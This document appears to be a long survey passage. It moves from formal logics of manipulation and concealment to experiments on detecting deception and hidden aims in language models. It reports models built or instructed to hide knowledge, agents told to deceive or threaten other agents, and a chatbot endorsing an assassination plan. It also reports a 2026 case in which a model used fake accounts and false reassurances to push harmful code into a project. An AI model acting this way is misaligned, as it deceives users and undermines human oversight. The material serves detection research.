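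At x she still cannot rule out y, so she does not know m, and the seller is still manipulating her. However, she believes that she is at u, where he is openly getting her to buy and she knows it. She therefore believes correctly that he is influencing her, but mistakenly thinks that she knows it. Stalnaker's principle allows a suspicious customer who overrates her evidence in this way, but not one who realises that it falls short of knowledge.

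*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* calls this principle probably the most controversial in Stalnaker's system and compares the belief it describes to being convinced. In that system, people believe φ exactly when, for all they know, they know φ. Ordinary suspicion is weaker than such belief. Someone who suspects a salesman will usually admit that she does not know, so KBE describes suspicion better without the principle.

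Doxastic concealment excludes both of these customers, whether or not we accept Stalnaker's principle, because it requires that the target not believe m. In KBE she also knows that she does not believe m, but she may still think it possible. Suppose her belief relation in the three-world model leads from each of x and y to both x and y. Then at x she believes neither m nor its negation, and the seller meets the definition with doxastic concealment even though he has only kept her undecided and has not convinced her that m is false.

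### What disclosure changes

Suppose a colleague tells the customer at x that the seller is deliberately getting her to buy and that she does not know it. Both claims are true when the colleague makes them. If she comes to know the first, the second becomes false and the concealment ends.

Discarding worlds, as in Holliday and Icard's framework, represents this poorly in KBE. Only x would remain, and the customer buys in x, so the purchase would count as a tautology. Nobody can deliberately bring about a tautology, so m would become false. The seller would seem to have stopped influencing her, even though only her knowledge has changed.

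*A Logic of Revelation and Concealment* (van der Hoek, Iliev and Wooldridge, 2012) describes actions that change what agents can see without changing the facts. Each agent sees the values of some variables and cannot distinguish two states in which those variables all have the same values. The action r(v, j) makes the variable v visible to agent j, and c(v, j) hides it from j.

This logic has no operator for deliberate effects, so let s be a variable that is true exactly where m is true. In the three-world model, a customer who sees q but not s can tell z from the other two worlds but cannot tell x from y. This is exactly the knowledge relation in the table. Once she also sees s, she can tell all three apart. The following formula is true in every model of the logic, where [r(s, j)] means "after someone reveals s to the customer":

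q ∧ s ∧ ¬K_j s → [r(s, j)] (q ∧ s ∧ K_j s)

She has still bought the laptop and the seller's influence was still deliberate, but now she knows about it. We can make the same change in KBE by having her knowledge and belief relations lead from each world only to itself and keeping everything else the same. Then m remains true at x, but the seller no longer satisfies the definition of manipulation, because the buyer knows m.

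A belief can also survive disclosure. Traders who learn who started a rumour and why may still believe it, and may be right to if they have checked it themselves. The history teacher's pupil knows all along what the teacher is doing, and this gives him no reason to doubt the date. Keeping a belief after disclosure is logically consistent, but we need experiments to find out how often people do so.

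Van der Hoek and colleagues' logic is too simple to capture some of what matters about disclosure. Revealing s before an action that changes the facts has the same result as revealing it afterwards, so it makes no difference whether the customer finds out before or after she pays. A real customer who finds out before paying may leave the shop. Revealing s and then hiding it also has the same result as only hiding it, as if the customer had forgotten what she saw. The logic is about seeing for oneself, but a customer who only hears about the seller's influence from his colleague gains knowledge only if she has good reason to trust the colleague.

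Agents in this logic always know which variables they cannot see. A customer who cannot see s knows that she is missing something about the seller's influence, and she could ask about it. Someone who has never wondered whether anyone is influencing her is in a worse position. Leturc and Bonnet considered treating concealment as a lack of awareness, but chose to treat it as a lack of knowledge and left awareness to future work.

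### Knowing it afterwards

When Goodin argued that manipulation is invisible, he listed the ways people talk about it. They say "I was manipulated", or they tell someone else "you are being manipulated". His list does not include "I am being manipulated". The derivation at the start of this section explains why that sentence is odd. If the speaker knows that a particular person is deliberately getting her to do a particular thing, that person has not concealed it from her.

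The past tense avoids the contradiction. KBE has no operator for time, but we can add an operator P, where P φ means that φ was true at some earlier moment. The customer's later discovery is then:

K_j P (m ∧ ¬K_j m)

By T, at some earlier moment the seller was getting her to buy and she did not know it. Her earlier ignorance is consistent with her knowledge now. One model uses the worlds x, y and z at two successive moments. At the first moment, her relations are those in the table. At the second, she has seen s, so she can tell all three worlds apart, and she also knows which moment it is. In world x at the second moment, she knows that the Moore sentence was true at the first.

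"You are being manipulated" can be true and informative when someone says it, but a listener who comes to know it by hearing it can then say only "I was being manipulated."

What she can truthfully add depends on the form of concealment. If she says "I suspected it all along", the seller may still have concealed his influence from her epistemically, but he had not concealed it doxastically if her suspicion amounted to belief. If she can truthfully say "I knew it all along", he had concealed it in neither way. The customer who overrated her evidence would have said this too, and she can conclude that he was manipulating her only once she realises that she did not know.

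## What an outside observer can infer

Suppose a consumer inspector suspects that a seller lies about battery life. The inspector asks a customer who believes the ten-hour claim φ whether the engineer knows that the claim is false, and she says she doesn't think so. The concealment theorem leads us to expect this answer if the seller lied to her, so it may look like evidence against the seller.

It is no evidence at all, because the theorem leads us to expect the same answer if he was honest. The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. By Bayes' rule:

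odds after = odds before × P(answer | dishonest persuasion) / P(answer | honest persuasion)

In KBE both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1. An inspector who thought there was a 5% chance that the seller was dishonest should still think the chance is 5% after the interview. Real customers sometimes hold clashing beliefs without noticing, so perhaps only 97% of them would give the expected answer. The ratio is still 1 if that percentage is the same for customers of honest and dishonest sellers, and the theorem gives no reason to think it differs.

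A customer with consistent beliefs who believes φ does not believe that the engineer knows φ is false, whether or not somebody persuaded her. Her answer is therefore informative only to an inspector who does not yet know what she thinks about the battery. Suppose a fifth of the customers whom nobody has persuaded believe that the engineer knows the claim is false. Then a persuaded customer is 1.25 times as likely as an unpersuaded one to give the expected answer, that she does not believe this, but the answer supports honest and dishonest persuasion equally.

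The opposite answer would be more useful. If the customer believes that the engineer knows the battery falls short, the seller has not deliberately made her believe that it lasts ten hours, though he may have lied to her and failed.

### Two sellers with the same sales talk

A better questionnaire about the customer's beliefs would not help. Imagine two sellers who show the same certificate and say the same words, although only one of them believes the ten-hour claim. The following model, which does not come from Leturc and Bonnet's paper, contains both:

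| World | φ | Seller's belief relation leads to | Customer's knowledge relation leads to | Customer's belief relation leads to | Seller's deliberate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (honest seller) | true | h | h, d | h | {h, d} |
| d (dishonest seller) | false | d | h, d | h | {h, d} |
| z (no sales talk) | false | z | z | z | none |

The seller's knowledge relation and both agents' action relations link each world only to itself, and the customer has no deliberate effects. At h and d, the seller deliberately makes the customer believe φ. At d he believes ¬φ and also deliberately ensures that she does not know this, so he is telling a credible lie. At h he is not lying, because he believes φ.

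No test of her beliefs alone can distinguish the two sellers, because her belief relation leads from both h and d to the same world. Every statement of the form "she believes that …" therefore has the same truth value at h and d, including statements about what she thinks the seller believes.

If a seller successfully conceals a fact about himself from a customer, such as his disbelief or his deliberate influence, an inspector who sees only her beliefs cannot establish that fact either, whatever the details of the model. In KBE, agents know what they believe and what they do not believe, so an agent has the same beliefs in any two worlds that the agent's knowledge relation connects. When the customer does not know the fact, her knowledge relation connects the actual world to one where the fact does not hold, and she has exactly the same beliefs there. In the online shop example, the customer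 has the same beliefs at w, where the seller is manipulating her, as at v, where Leturc and Bonnet describe no deliberate influence on the purchase.

The inspector can learn more by combining her beliefs with other facts. Suppose she tests the battery and finds that it dies after six hours. If, for illustration, 10% of honest sellers' claims and 80% of dishonest sellers' claims turn out to be false, the likelihood ratio is 8, and a 5% suspicion of dishonesty rises to about 30%. Dishonest sellers may also choose different words from honest ones, which would give her further evidence.

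### What the inspector has to establish

The definitions of the credible lie and of manipulation show which facts are missing.

| What to establish | Formula | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's own belief | B_i ¬φ | a credible lie |
| His deliberate effects | E^d_i B_j φ for a belief, E^d_i E_j q for a purchase | a credible lie, source concealment (belief); manipulation (purchase) |
| The customer's ignorance of those effects, as something he deliberately ensures | ¬K_j E^d_i B_j φ or ¬K_j E^d_i E_j q, inside another E^d_i | source concealment, manipulation |

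By the published definitions, the seller may bring about the belief or the purchase only as part of a larger deliberate effect. For a lie to be credible, he must also keep the customer from knowing that he disbelieves the claim, but he need not hide that he is trying to convince her. Manipulation does not require a false statement, so if an inspector finds that the seller believes everything he said, that rules out lying but not manipulation.

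The deliberate effects are the hardest of these facts to observe. If we remove {h, d} from the seller's list at h and d in the model above and change nothing else, he still gives the same talk and the customer still believes φ, but her belief is now a side effect. The inspector can use outcomes to rule out that an effect was deliberate, because the seller's actions ensure everything he deliberately brings about. Establishing that an effect was deliberate requires evidence about his plans, such as a sales manual or his messages to colleagues.

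The customer's ignorance is easier to observe, but asking her about it can end it. If she is asked "Did you know that he was steering you towards this laptop?", she may learn from the question that he was. The inspector should therefore begin by asking her why she bought the laptop.

In KBE, the seller knows what he believes and what he is deliberately doing. A full and honest answer from him would settle the first two rows of the table and part of the third, which is why so much formal work is about how to get honest answers.

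### Clearing a seller

An inspector who has complete information about the seller can still clear him of manipulation only relative to a finite set of statements, Σ. The definition of manipulation requires that he deliberately bring about the purchase, the customer's ignorance and some further statement ψ from Σ. Suppose he deliberately gets her to buy but keeps her ignorant only as part of a plan that also wins him the monthly sales contest. If Σ contains no statement equivalent to his winning the contest, and no other statement that fits the plan, he does not count as a manipulator. If the inspector then adds the statement that he wins the contest to Σ, he counts as one, although nothing about him has changed.

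Adding statements to Σ can never reverse a finding of manipulation, because one suitable ψ is enough to meet the definition. It can reverse a finding of no manipulation, so Leturc and Bonnet treat that finding as certain only if no agent considers statements outside Σ. A critic could easily reject that assumption, since a clever persuader may think of plans the inspector has not thought of.

Σ can omit combinations of topics as well as whole topics. Leturc and Bonnet require Σ to contain the parts of its statements and their negations, but not every combination of them. A set that includes the contest and a holiday bonus separately can still omit a plan that involves both. Ten possible additional aims have 1,023 combinations, and a thorough inspector would have to check them all.

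### Influence that others cannot notice

In the cases so far, the inspector knew that there had been a sales talk. Naumov and Orejola (2023), in *Shhh! The Logic of Clandestine Operations*, study actions that outsiders do not notice at all. They use the US Department of Defense's distinction between covert operations, which hide who is acting, and clandestine operations, which hide that anything is happening. KBE's manipulator only needs to be covert, since the customer knows that she has bought a laptop.

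Naumov and Orejola's main example is Operation Anadyr, in which Soviet forces secretly deployed nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. Their model represents it as a move by the Russians and the Cubans from a state without missiles to a state with them, two states that the Americans cannot distinguish. They require the same of every operation in their games, so nobody outside the acting group can tell the state before from the state after. An outsider therefore knows the same things before and after, and passive observation provides no evidence of the operation.

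They write □_C φ for "group C knows which clandestine operation it can execute to achieve φ", and give a set of axioms that they prove sound and complete. One of their lemmas is good news for inspectors:

K_E ¬K_F φ → ¬□_F φ, if groups E and F have no members in common

If the outsiders in E know that F does not know φ, F has no clandestine operation to achieve φ. Such an operation would leave F knowing φ without changing what E knows. Since whatever E knows is true, F would both know φ and not know it. So nobody can secretly change a fact that an outsider continues to know. If the Americans had known, and not just believed, that there were no missiles in Cuba, no clandestine operation could have put missiles there.

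The obvious assumption to reject is that concealment must be perfect. Naumov and Orejola consider only operations that leave no trace, to keep the presentation simple, and their results describe what follows from such operations, not how common they are. In their model, an observer can also act to distinguish states that can't be distinguished by waiting. The American U-2 flight over Cuba on 14 October 1962 did this, because its photographs would have been different if there had been no missiles.

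An inspector can use the same method on the two sellers by showing each of them a test in which the battery dies after six hours, then listening to their next sales talk. An honest seller who accepts the test will stop claiming that the battery lasts ten hours, but a dishonest one may continue. This works only if the sellers do not suspect that someone is watching, so the inspector has to act secretly too.

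In *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026) show how a message can change one person's beliefs without affecting anyone else's. In their example, the brothers Balder, Loki and Thor are preparing for an exam with a single question, whether p is true. None of them knows the answer. Loki tells Balder, falsely, that Thor has boasted of knowing that the answer is p. Balder seems to see through the trick, so Loki thinks it has failed. In fact, Balder now believes that both his brothers think the answer is p, although he does not trust Thor enough to believe this himself.

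The standard method of updating possible-worlds models would make Balder's beliefs inconsistent here, because the brothers' ignorance was common belief. Schlögl and colleagues instead split the model into private parts, one for each person's view and for each view of somebody else's view, and update only the parts that the message concerns. They prove three results for goals that consist of added beliefs:

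- The update always produces the intended beliefs.
- The beliefs of everyone whom it does not target stay exactly as they were.
- It makes a target's beliefs inconsistent only if the target had already ruled out the new information, and the same holds for what the target thinks others believe.

Interviewing Thor would reveal nothing, by the second result. Interviewing Loki about the effect of his lie would not help either, because he is wrong about it. In KBE he would not have deliberately changed Balder's beliefs at all, since agents there know their own deliberate effects. But an inspector who had asked Balder about his beliefs before and after the lie would notice that they had changed. This would show that something had influenced Balder, but not whether it was a lie or an honest mistake about Thor.

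A critic could object that the method assumes a perfectly private channel, whereas a real Thor might overhear the conversation or notice that Balder is behaving differently. Schlögl and colleagues want computers to communicate privately, so they have no reason to offer a way to detect it. They also consider only goals that add beliefs and leave goals such as "the customer does not believe that he is influencing her" to future work, so their theorems do not cover KBE's forms of deliberate concealment.

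### Finding out what the persuader believes

The direct way to learn the seller's belief is to ask him, and a fine can give him a reason to answer honestly if the truth will come out later. Suppose the inspector asks for the probability that the battery lasts ten hours, tests it, and fines the seller €100 times the squared difference between his number and the result (1 if it lasts, 0 if it doesn't). A seller who privately thinks the probability is 20% expects to pay €16 if he says so and €65 if he says 90%. Whatever he believes, he expects the smallest fine if he reports it truthfully, which makes the scheme what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. It fails if the lie earns him more than the €49 it adds to his expected fine, or if nobody can test the battery.

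Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, want to train an AI system that answers honestly even when no reward depends on the answer, including on questions whose answers its developers cannot check. A scoring rule cannot provide this. They call an answer truthful if it is true and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. For example, a referee who trusts his usually reliable linesmen and repeats a mistaken call of theirs is honest but not truthful.

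When a system has the capability and information to work out the right answer, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honest ones, as long as somebody can recognise which answers are true. The difficulty arises when nobody can. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both policies earn full reward on every example. They differ only after training, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

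Their impossibility theorem generalises this case. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that does not distinguish between systems that perform perfectly in training may produce one that predicts the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system predicts the evaluator.

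The assumption of indifference is the most questionable, because real training methods may favour some solutions over others. If honest reporting is simpler than modelling an engineer, they may favour honesty. The theorem also rules out only certainty, which an inspector who works with likelihood ratios does not need, and it gives no probability that training will go wrong. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest basing feedback on what researchers can read from a system's internal workings, which would put the method outside the theorem's scope. Even a full solution would supply only part of what the inspector needs. It would reveal what a system believes about the battery, but their definition does not cover questions about what the system is trying to bring about.

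In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) consider an observer who sees only a model's text. They call a model honest if it almost always answers correctly when a question has an answer and almost always declines when it has none. In their example, someone asks what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study, which exists in one world but not in another. A model that responds only to the wording gives each possible response with the same probability in both worlds. If ε is the permitted error, being honest in both would require the model to give the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε and to decline with probability at least 1 − ε. When ε is below one half, these probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

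The proof assumes that the model is the same in both worlds, but in the world where the study exists, the model's training data might include it. The argument therefore works best for facts too obscure to affect the training data.

Giving the model access to documents avoids this problem but creates another. If checking an answer takes more work than the supervisor can do, the supervisor cannot distinguish a correct answer from a plausible invention and rewards both equally, so the model cannot learn the difference from the reward. Additional judges do not help if each sees only what the previous one passes on. A critic can reject the assumed limit on checking, and Mason and Anand partly agree. They restrict their claim to checks on a system already in use and accept that people who prepare training data may take as long as they like.

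Mason and Anand propose that providers release more than text, in particular the entropy of each word choice, which measures how undecided the model was about what to write next. Entropy separated questions with known answers from unanswerable ones with a score of 0.757, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, because they were most confident when they were making things up. A reader who distrusted confident answers would therefore have scored between 0.64 and 0.72 from text alone, although Mason and Anand treat the result as a failure of text. Their theorems apply only to invented answers that the supervisor cannot tell from correct ones, and many in their tests evidently could be told apart.

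Entropy, which measures how confidently a model writes, is also a poor guide to lying. Mason and Anand found it misleading for citations because models invent citations more fluently than they recall real ones. They leave open whether developers could train a model to keep its entropy low while it invents things. If a model has information that the battery falls short but is already set to claim ten hours, it might write the claim with low entropy.

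Persuasion also often takes several steps, so a single answer may reveal little. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) follows a listener's beliefs through a whole conversation. It defines manipulation as requiring a change of belief, concealment and intent. Each message is an argument that can support or attack others. The listener's belief in an argument has a strength between 0 and 1, and the listener believes the argument if that strength is above a chosen threshold.

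One example applies the model to a conversation between a chatbot and a man later sentenced to nine years in prison for attempting to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He told the chatbot that he thought killing her was his purpose. It called this wise, and when he asked why, it replied that he was very well trained. In the model, the strength of his belief in this purpose starts at 0.2, rises to 0.8 after the chatbot's approval, falls to 0.4 when he questions it, and returns to 0.8 after the reply. The threshold for belief is 0.3, so he keeps the belief once he has formed it. With a threshold of 0.5, he would have lost it and then regained it.

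Brännström and colleagues conclude that the chatbot manipulated him into believing that his plan was wise. This assumes that the chatbot disbelieved its own approval and intended him to believe it, and the transcript cannot confirm either assumption. They state that the arguments are observable but the beliefs are not, and they leave the automated analysis of real dialogues to future work. As with the two sellers, the same words could have a different source, here a chatbot that merely agrees with whatever users tell it. Their notion of concealment also differs from KBE's. It requires that the listener see each link in a chain of arguments without seeing that the first argument bears directly on the conclusion. He could therefore know all along that the chatbot was trying to convince him.

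### How many alarms are correct

Suppose that, despite these obstacles, somebody builds a detector that flags 80% of manipulative conversations and 5% of the others. Suppose also that 1% of conversations are manipulative. (All three numbers are illustrative.) Out of 10,000 conversations, the detector flags 80 of the 100 manipulative ones and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct.

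The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 16, far better than the theorem's ratio of 1, but it multiplies odds of only 1 to 99. The same detector performs very differently where manipulation is more or less common:

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Correct alarms per 10,000 conversations | False alarms per 10,000 conversations | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
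| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

Researchers often test detectors on balanced sets, such as the 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions that Mason and Anand used. Even if 94% of a detector's alarms are correct on such a set, six out of seven could be false in use. Mason and Anand warn that thresholds tuned on their set will not carry over directly to real deployments.

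At 1% prevalence, adding a second detector with the same error rates and counting only conversations that both flag would raise the share of correct alarms from 14% to about 72%, assuming their mistakes are independent. Two detectors that read the same transcript are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the second should use different evidence, such as the persuader's instructions or its behaviour in a secret test.

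## Tests of detection on language models and their users

Suppose the shop replaces its seller with a chatbot built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue a text one word at a time. To accuse the chatbot of a credible lie or manipulation, the inspector has to establish what it believes or what it deliberately brings about. It is far from clear that a language model believes anything or does anything deliberately.

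### Belief and aim in a language model

A researcher who says that the chatbot believes the battery lasts less than ten hours could mean several things. The chatbot might give this answer whenever it is asked plainly and its instructions don't favour another. Researchers might be able to read the answer from the model's internal calculations. Or assuming that the chatbot has this belief might best explain its behaviour, for example if it promises customers ten hours but schedules the shop's own display laptops for recharging after six.

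Deliberate effects are no easier to identify. The aim might be in the shop owner's instructions or in a plan that the chatbot writes before each reply. It might also be unwritten and evident only because customers leave with the same laptop whatever they came in for.

The best case against using these words is that a language model may have no view of its own. It learned from people who disagree, and it can continue a text in the voice of any of them. It may say ten hours when the shop tells it to play a seller and six when a magazine tells it to play a reviewer. A human actor would still have an opinion after the performance, but a critic can deny that the chatbot has one, since a request for its honest opinion is just one more text to continue. KBE makes the objection stronger because its agents have consistent beliefs, know what they believe and know what they are deliberately doing. A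 chatbot whose answer changes with the wording of the question may meet none of these conditions. The words can also lead readers to imagine a schemer when the evidence is only that the chatbot gave different answers to two different questions.

How far the objection applies depends on how a given model behaves. If the chatbot gives the battery life as six hours across many wordings of the question, uses that figure when it plans, and gives ten only when a sale is at stake, then describing it as believing six and saying ten lets us predict what it will do next. Much of the use of the word "belief" for people is in making such predictions. If the chatbot's answers vary widely, it has no belief about the battery in this sense, and its sales talk is closer to bullshit, as Sakama and colleagues define it, than to lying.

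Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, take the same functional approach to coercion between AI agents. They grant that such agents may not experience harm, but one agent can still threaten another with a loss because agents have tasks to finish and tools they rely on. Here "belief" and "aim" are shorthand for patterns in what a system does, which experiments can check for.

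### Knowledge that a model conceals

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, built models that hide what they know, so that they could test a detector on cases where the truth was known. They took three models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and made versions that each feign ignorance of one topic: athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. A model "knows" about athletes, in effect, if it would answer questions about them when nothing made it hold back.

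A real auditor would not know which topic to ask about, so the detector read short stories that the models had written on unrelated prompts. The detector was a small language model trained to distinguish stories by honest models from stories by concealing ones. Half of the test stories came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The results depended on how Ashok and colleagues produced the concealment. When they retrained a model to conceal, the detector was right more than 95% of the time, even for models and topics it had never seen. But the retraining also made the stories more repetitive and less fluent, so the detector may have recognised damaged writing rather than concealment. When they only instructed a model to conceal, its writing did not suffer in this way, and the detector did much worse. Its accuracy reached at most 73% after training on stories by the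 model it was judging, and it failed in most cases with unfamiliar models and topics. Only the easier test supports Ashok and colleagues' conclusion that detectors can consistently find instructed concealment in models of around 8 billion parameters.

Even the easier test failed for larger models. When Ashok and colleagues tried the detector on Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it gave every story the same label, and a bigger detector did not help. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, instructed concealment became harder to detect as model size increased. A detector that labels everything alike has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its labels give an auditor no evidence. Even the 73% accuracy is weak evidence. If the errors split evenly between false positives and false negatives, a single flagged story would raise a 5% suspicion to about 12%.

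Ten computer science graduates also tried the task on a model with 8 billion parameters, after studying labelled examples. They were right 64% of the time for instructed concealment and 70% for one of the retrained models. For instructed concealment, however, they agreed about individual stories barely more often than chance.

None of these stories contains a lie. The experiment looks for signs in unrelated writing that a model is prepared to conceal something, which is harder than catching a model while it feigns ignorance. Ashok and colleagues also adapted an earlier lie detector, which asks a model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, and it wrongly flagged the honest version of Llama3-70B. These failures involve detectors that use only text, so a large model's internal workings may still be more informative. Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to those workings.

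Another approach is to compare what a model says with a belief that researchers elicit separately. Suppose the inspector asks the chatbot about the battery twenty times, in different words and without mentioning a sale, and it says six hours nineteen times. If it then tells customers ten hours, she has evidence that it is contradicting its usual answer and not merely making a mistake. But the sales instructions may contain information that changes the answer, such as a new test certificate. The comparison also fails if the chatbot hides the six-hour figure from everyone, because it will then say ten hours in the neutral setting too. The models that Ashok and colleagues built would defeat the comparison in this way.

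Smith and colleagues use a method close to this one. In three of their five settings, one AI agent asks another to approve a proposal, and the second agent checks it against a reference document such as a data-protection policy. Every proposal contains a reason to reject it. A language model grader then flags any statement by the first agent that contradicts the documents. Separately, the researchers ask the first agent whether it said anything it believed to be false.

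The first check, against the documents, cannot show whether the speaker lied, because a statement that contradicts them may be an honest mistake and a true statement may be a lie. Only the second check is about the speaker's belief, but it relies on the word of an agent that may just have followed an instruction to deceive. The agent may also have no record of what it "believed" when it wrote the message, and may simply reread the conversation and judge its own statements as any other reader would. In that case, an admission is good evidence that the agent *can* tell the statement was false, but weaker evidence about why it made the statement.

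### Aims that a model conceals

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether language models can recognise hidden intentions in other models' replies. The paper uses the term for covert patterns of behaviour that steer what users think or do, and lists ten kinds, including covert product promotion, false claims of expertise, invented consensus, emotional manipulation and excessive caution. The researchers generated 4,000 prompts and had two small models answer them, with instructions that produced a hidden intention in half of the replies. Because they planted the intentions themselves, they know reliably which replies contain one.

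Srivastav and colleagues tested the judges under two main conditions. In the first, they told the judges which kind of intention to look for. In the second, they gave the judges only a general description of manipulation, as if the judges were auditors who did not know what to expect. The table gives average error rates for four judges in the second condition. The last two columns follow from those rates by Bayes' rule.

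| Judge | Manipulative replies missed | Innocent replies flagged | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Share of alarms that are correct if 1% of replies are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4.2 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7.3 | 7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 16 | 14% |

An alarm from o3 is as informative as one from the hypothetical detector in the inspector's base-rate calculation, but o3 misses more than half of the manipulative replies, compared with a fifth for that detector. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four judges, raises fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but misses more manipulation.

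Telling the judge what to look for helps. GPT-4.1 then misses 12% of the replies it should flag and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At a prevalence of 1%, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

Srivastav and colleagues also gave three judges all ten definitions at once. They report that this improved detection, and it did on their balanced test set, as measured by a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. But the results were worse for an auditor who expects manipulation to be rare, because a judge checking for ten things finds one of them in many harmless replies. GPT-4.1 now missed only 9% of manipulative replies but flagged 29% of innocent ones, which lowers the likelihood ratio of an alarm from 4.2 to about 3. For o3, the ratio falls from 16 to about 5.

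The test was easy in some respects, because each reply stood alone and expressed its intention openly. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since a judge could lose marks for noticing a second, unplanned intention in a reply.

A larger doubt is whether these intentions were hidden at all, since nobody asked whether a user would have noticed them. To show that all ten kinds occur in models already in public use, Srivastav and colleagues collected replies from such models and had three people label them. One of their examples of emotional manipulation is a reply from Grok 3 to a user who felt fat and had ordered a family-size pizza. Grok mocked the user for self-indulgence, which the user could hardly miss. Replies like this one also have no known correct label, because the researchers did not plant the intention. The labels show that people recognise such patterns in the text, but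 not that the system had an aim. Srivastav and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that hidden intentions can also arise from training without anyone intending them.

Smith and colleagues get closer to measuring deliberate effects by comparing agents with and without an instruction to influence the other side. E_i does not measure the difference this instruction makes. In the three approval settings, an instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, an instruction to persuade by 19, and an instruction to coerce by 6. Some of this increase came from persistence, because the instructed agents could keep arguing after a rejection, while the runs without an instruction ended at the first decision. In another setting, where two agents worked together on a research problem, an instruction to persuade raised the share of runs in which the partner changed direction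 by 21 percentage points.

One of their results is bad news for an inspector who relies on interviews. Most of the models that used coercion made explicit threats, some of them against a named person. The agent that gave its approval never cited a threat as its reason. Nothing was secret here, since the threats were in the messages it had received, and yet an inspector who asked it why it had approved would have learned nothing about them. (The threats may also have made no difference in many of these cases, as the effect of coercion was small.)

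In all of these experiments the researchers supplied the aim. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a case in which nobody asked for the persuasion. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. To pass the test, the model tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It proposed the change from one invented account, praised it from a second, pressed the project's maintainer by email and gave false reassurances to a user who asked questions. The two accounts were meant to look like two people, which would have been source concealment in Leturc and Bonnet's sense, but alert people stopped the attempt.

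Levy and colleagues consider the risk that AI systems might talk people into decisions that weaken human control over AI, such as dropping a promising safety project. They break this risk into the probabilities that a person discusses the decision with an AI system, that the system tries to persuade them, and that they give in. This is useful for detection because the value of any alarm depends on the base rate of attempted persuasion, which the second probability sets and nobody has measured.

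They asked eight researchers to assess five scenarios. The researchers found most of the scenarios realistic but disagreed widely about which was the most dangerous. Some who gave low estimates thought that a system would struggle to get past monitors that look for persuasion. The error rates that Srivastav and colleagues found give little support to that confidence. A monitor that reads a whole exchange and knows which decision is at stake would have more information than a judge that sees a single reply, but Levy and colleagues did not test such a monitor.

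### How far people's beliefs move

Whether a text looks manipulative is a separate question from whether it changes anyone's mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports an experiment in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. For most of them, the researchers had given the model a hidden aim, which was harmful in some conversations and benign in others. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing might talk to a model that was steering people towards riskier investments. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. In the investing example, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

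Their ratings changed by an average of about 16 points, up or down. The odds of a shift towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when there was a harmful aim.

The researchers then ran the instructions from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on all the conversations. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the shift (between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The researchers point out that these detectors classify language and do not predict behaviour. The detectors may still have recognised manipulation, because the shift also includes changes of mind that had nothing to do with the hidden aim, and a manipulative sentence may leave its reader unmoved.

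Four language models that received the transcript and the first rating predicted the shifts better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their success was still modest. Someone who always guessed the average shift would typically be off by about 22 points (the standard deviation of the shifts), while GPT-4o, the best of the four, was typically off by 20.

Two trained annotators read 17 of the conversations to check whether GPT-4o had pursued its assigned aim. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.5 to conversations with a hidden aim and 1.4 to those without. A language model given the same instructions also rated the first group higher, but by much less (2.2 against 1.2). So people who were looking for the aim could find signs of it in these conversations. The participants were not looking for it, and neither the shifts nor the detector scores measure what they noticed.

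In a survey question after the conversation, participants rated how manipulative the assistant had been, in the sense of pushing them towards a hidden incentive. Their answers bear directly on doxastic concealment, although the question may have made some of them suspicious, as the inspector's question could. The paper's main analyses, however, are about belief change.

### What happens when people find out

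Disclosing hidden influence does not always undo the belief that concealment protected, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports how much belief change disclosure prevents. In the experiment, 488 people in the United States asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. About half of them used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click to see the wording, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

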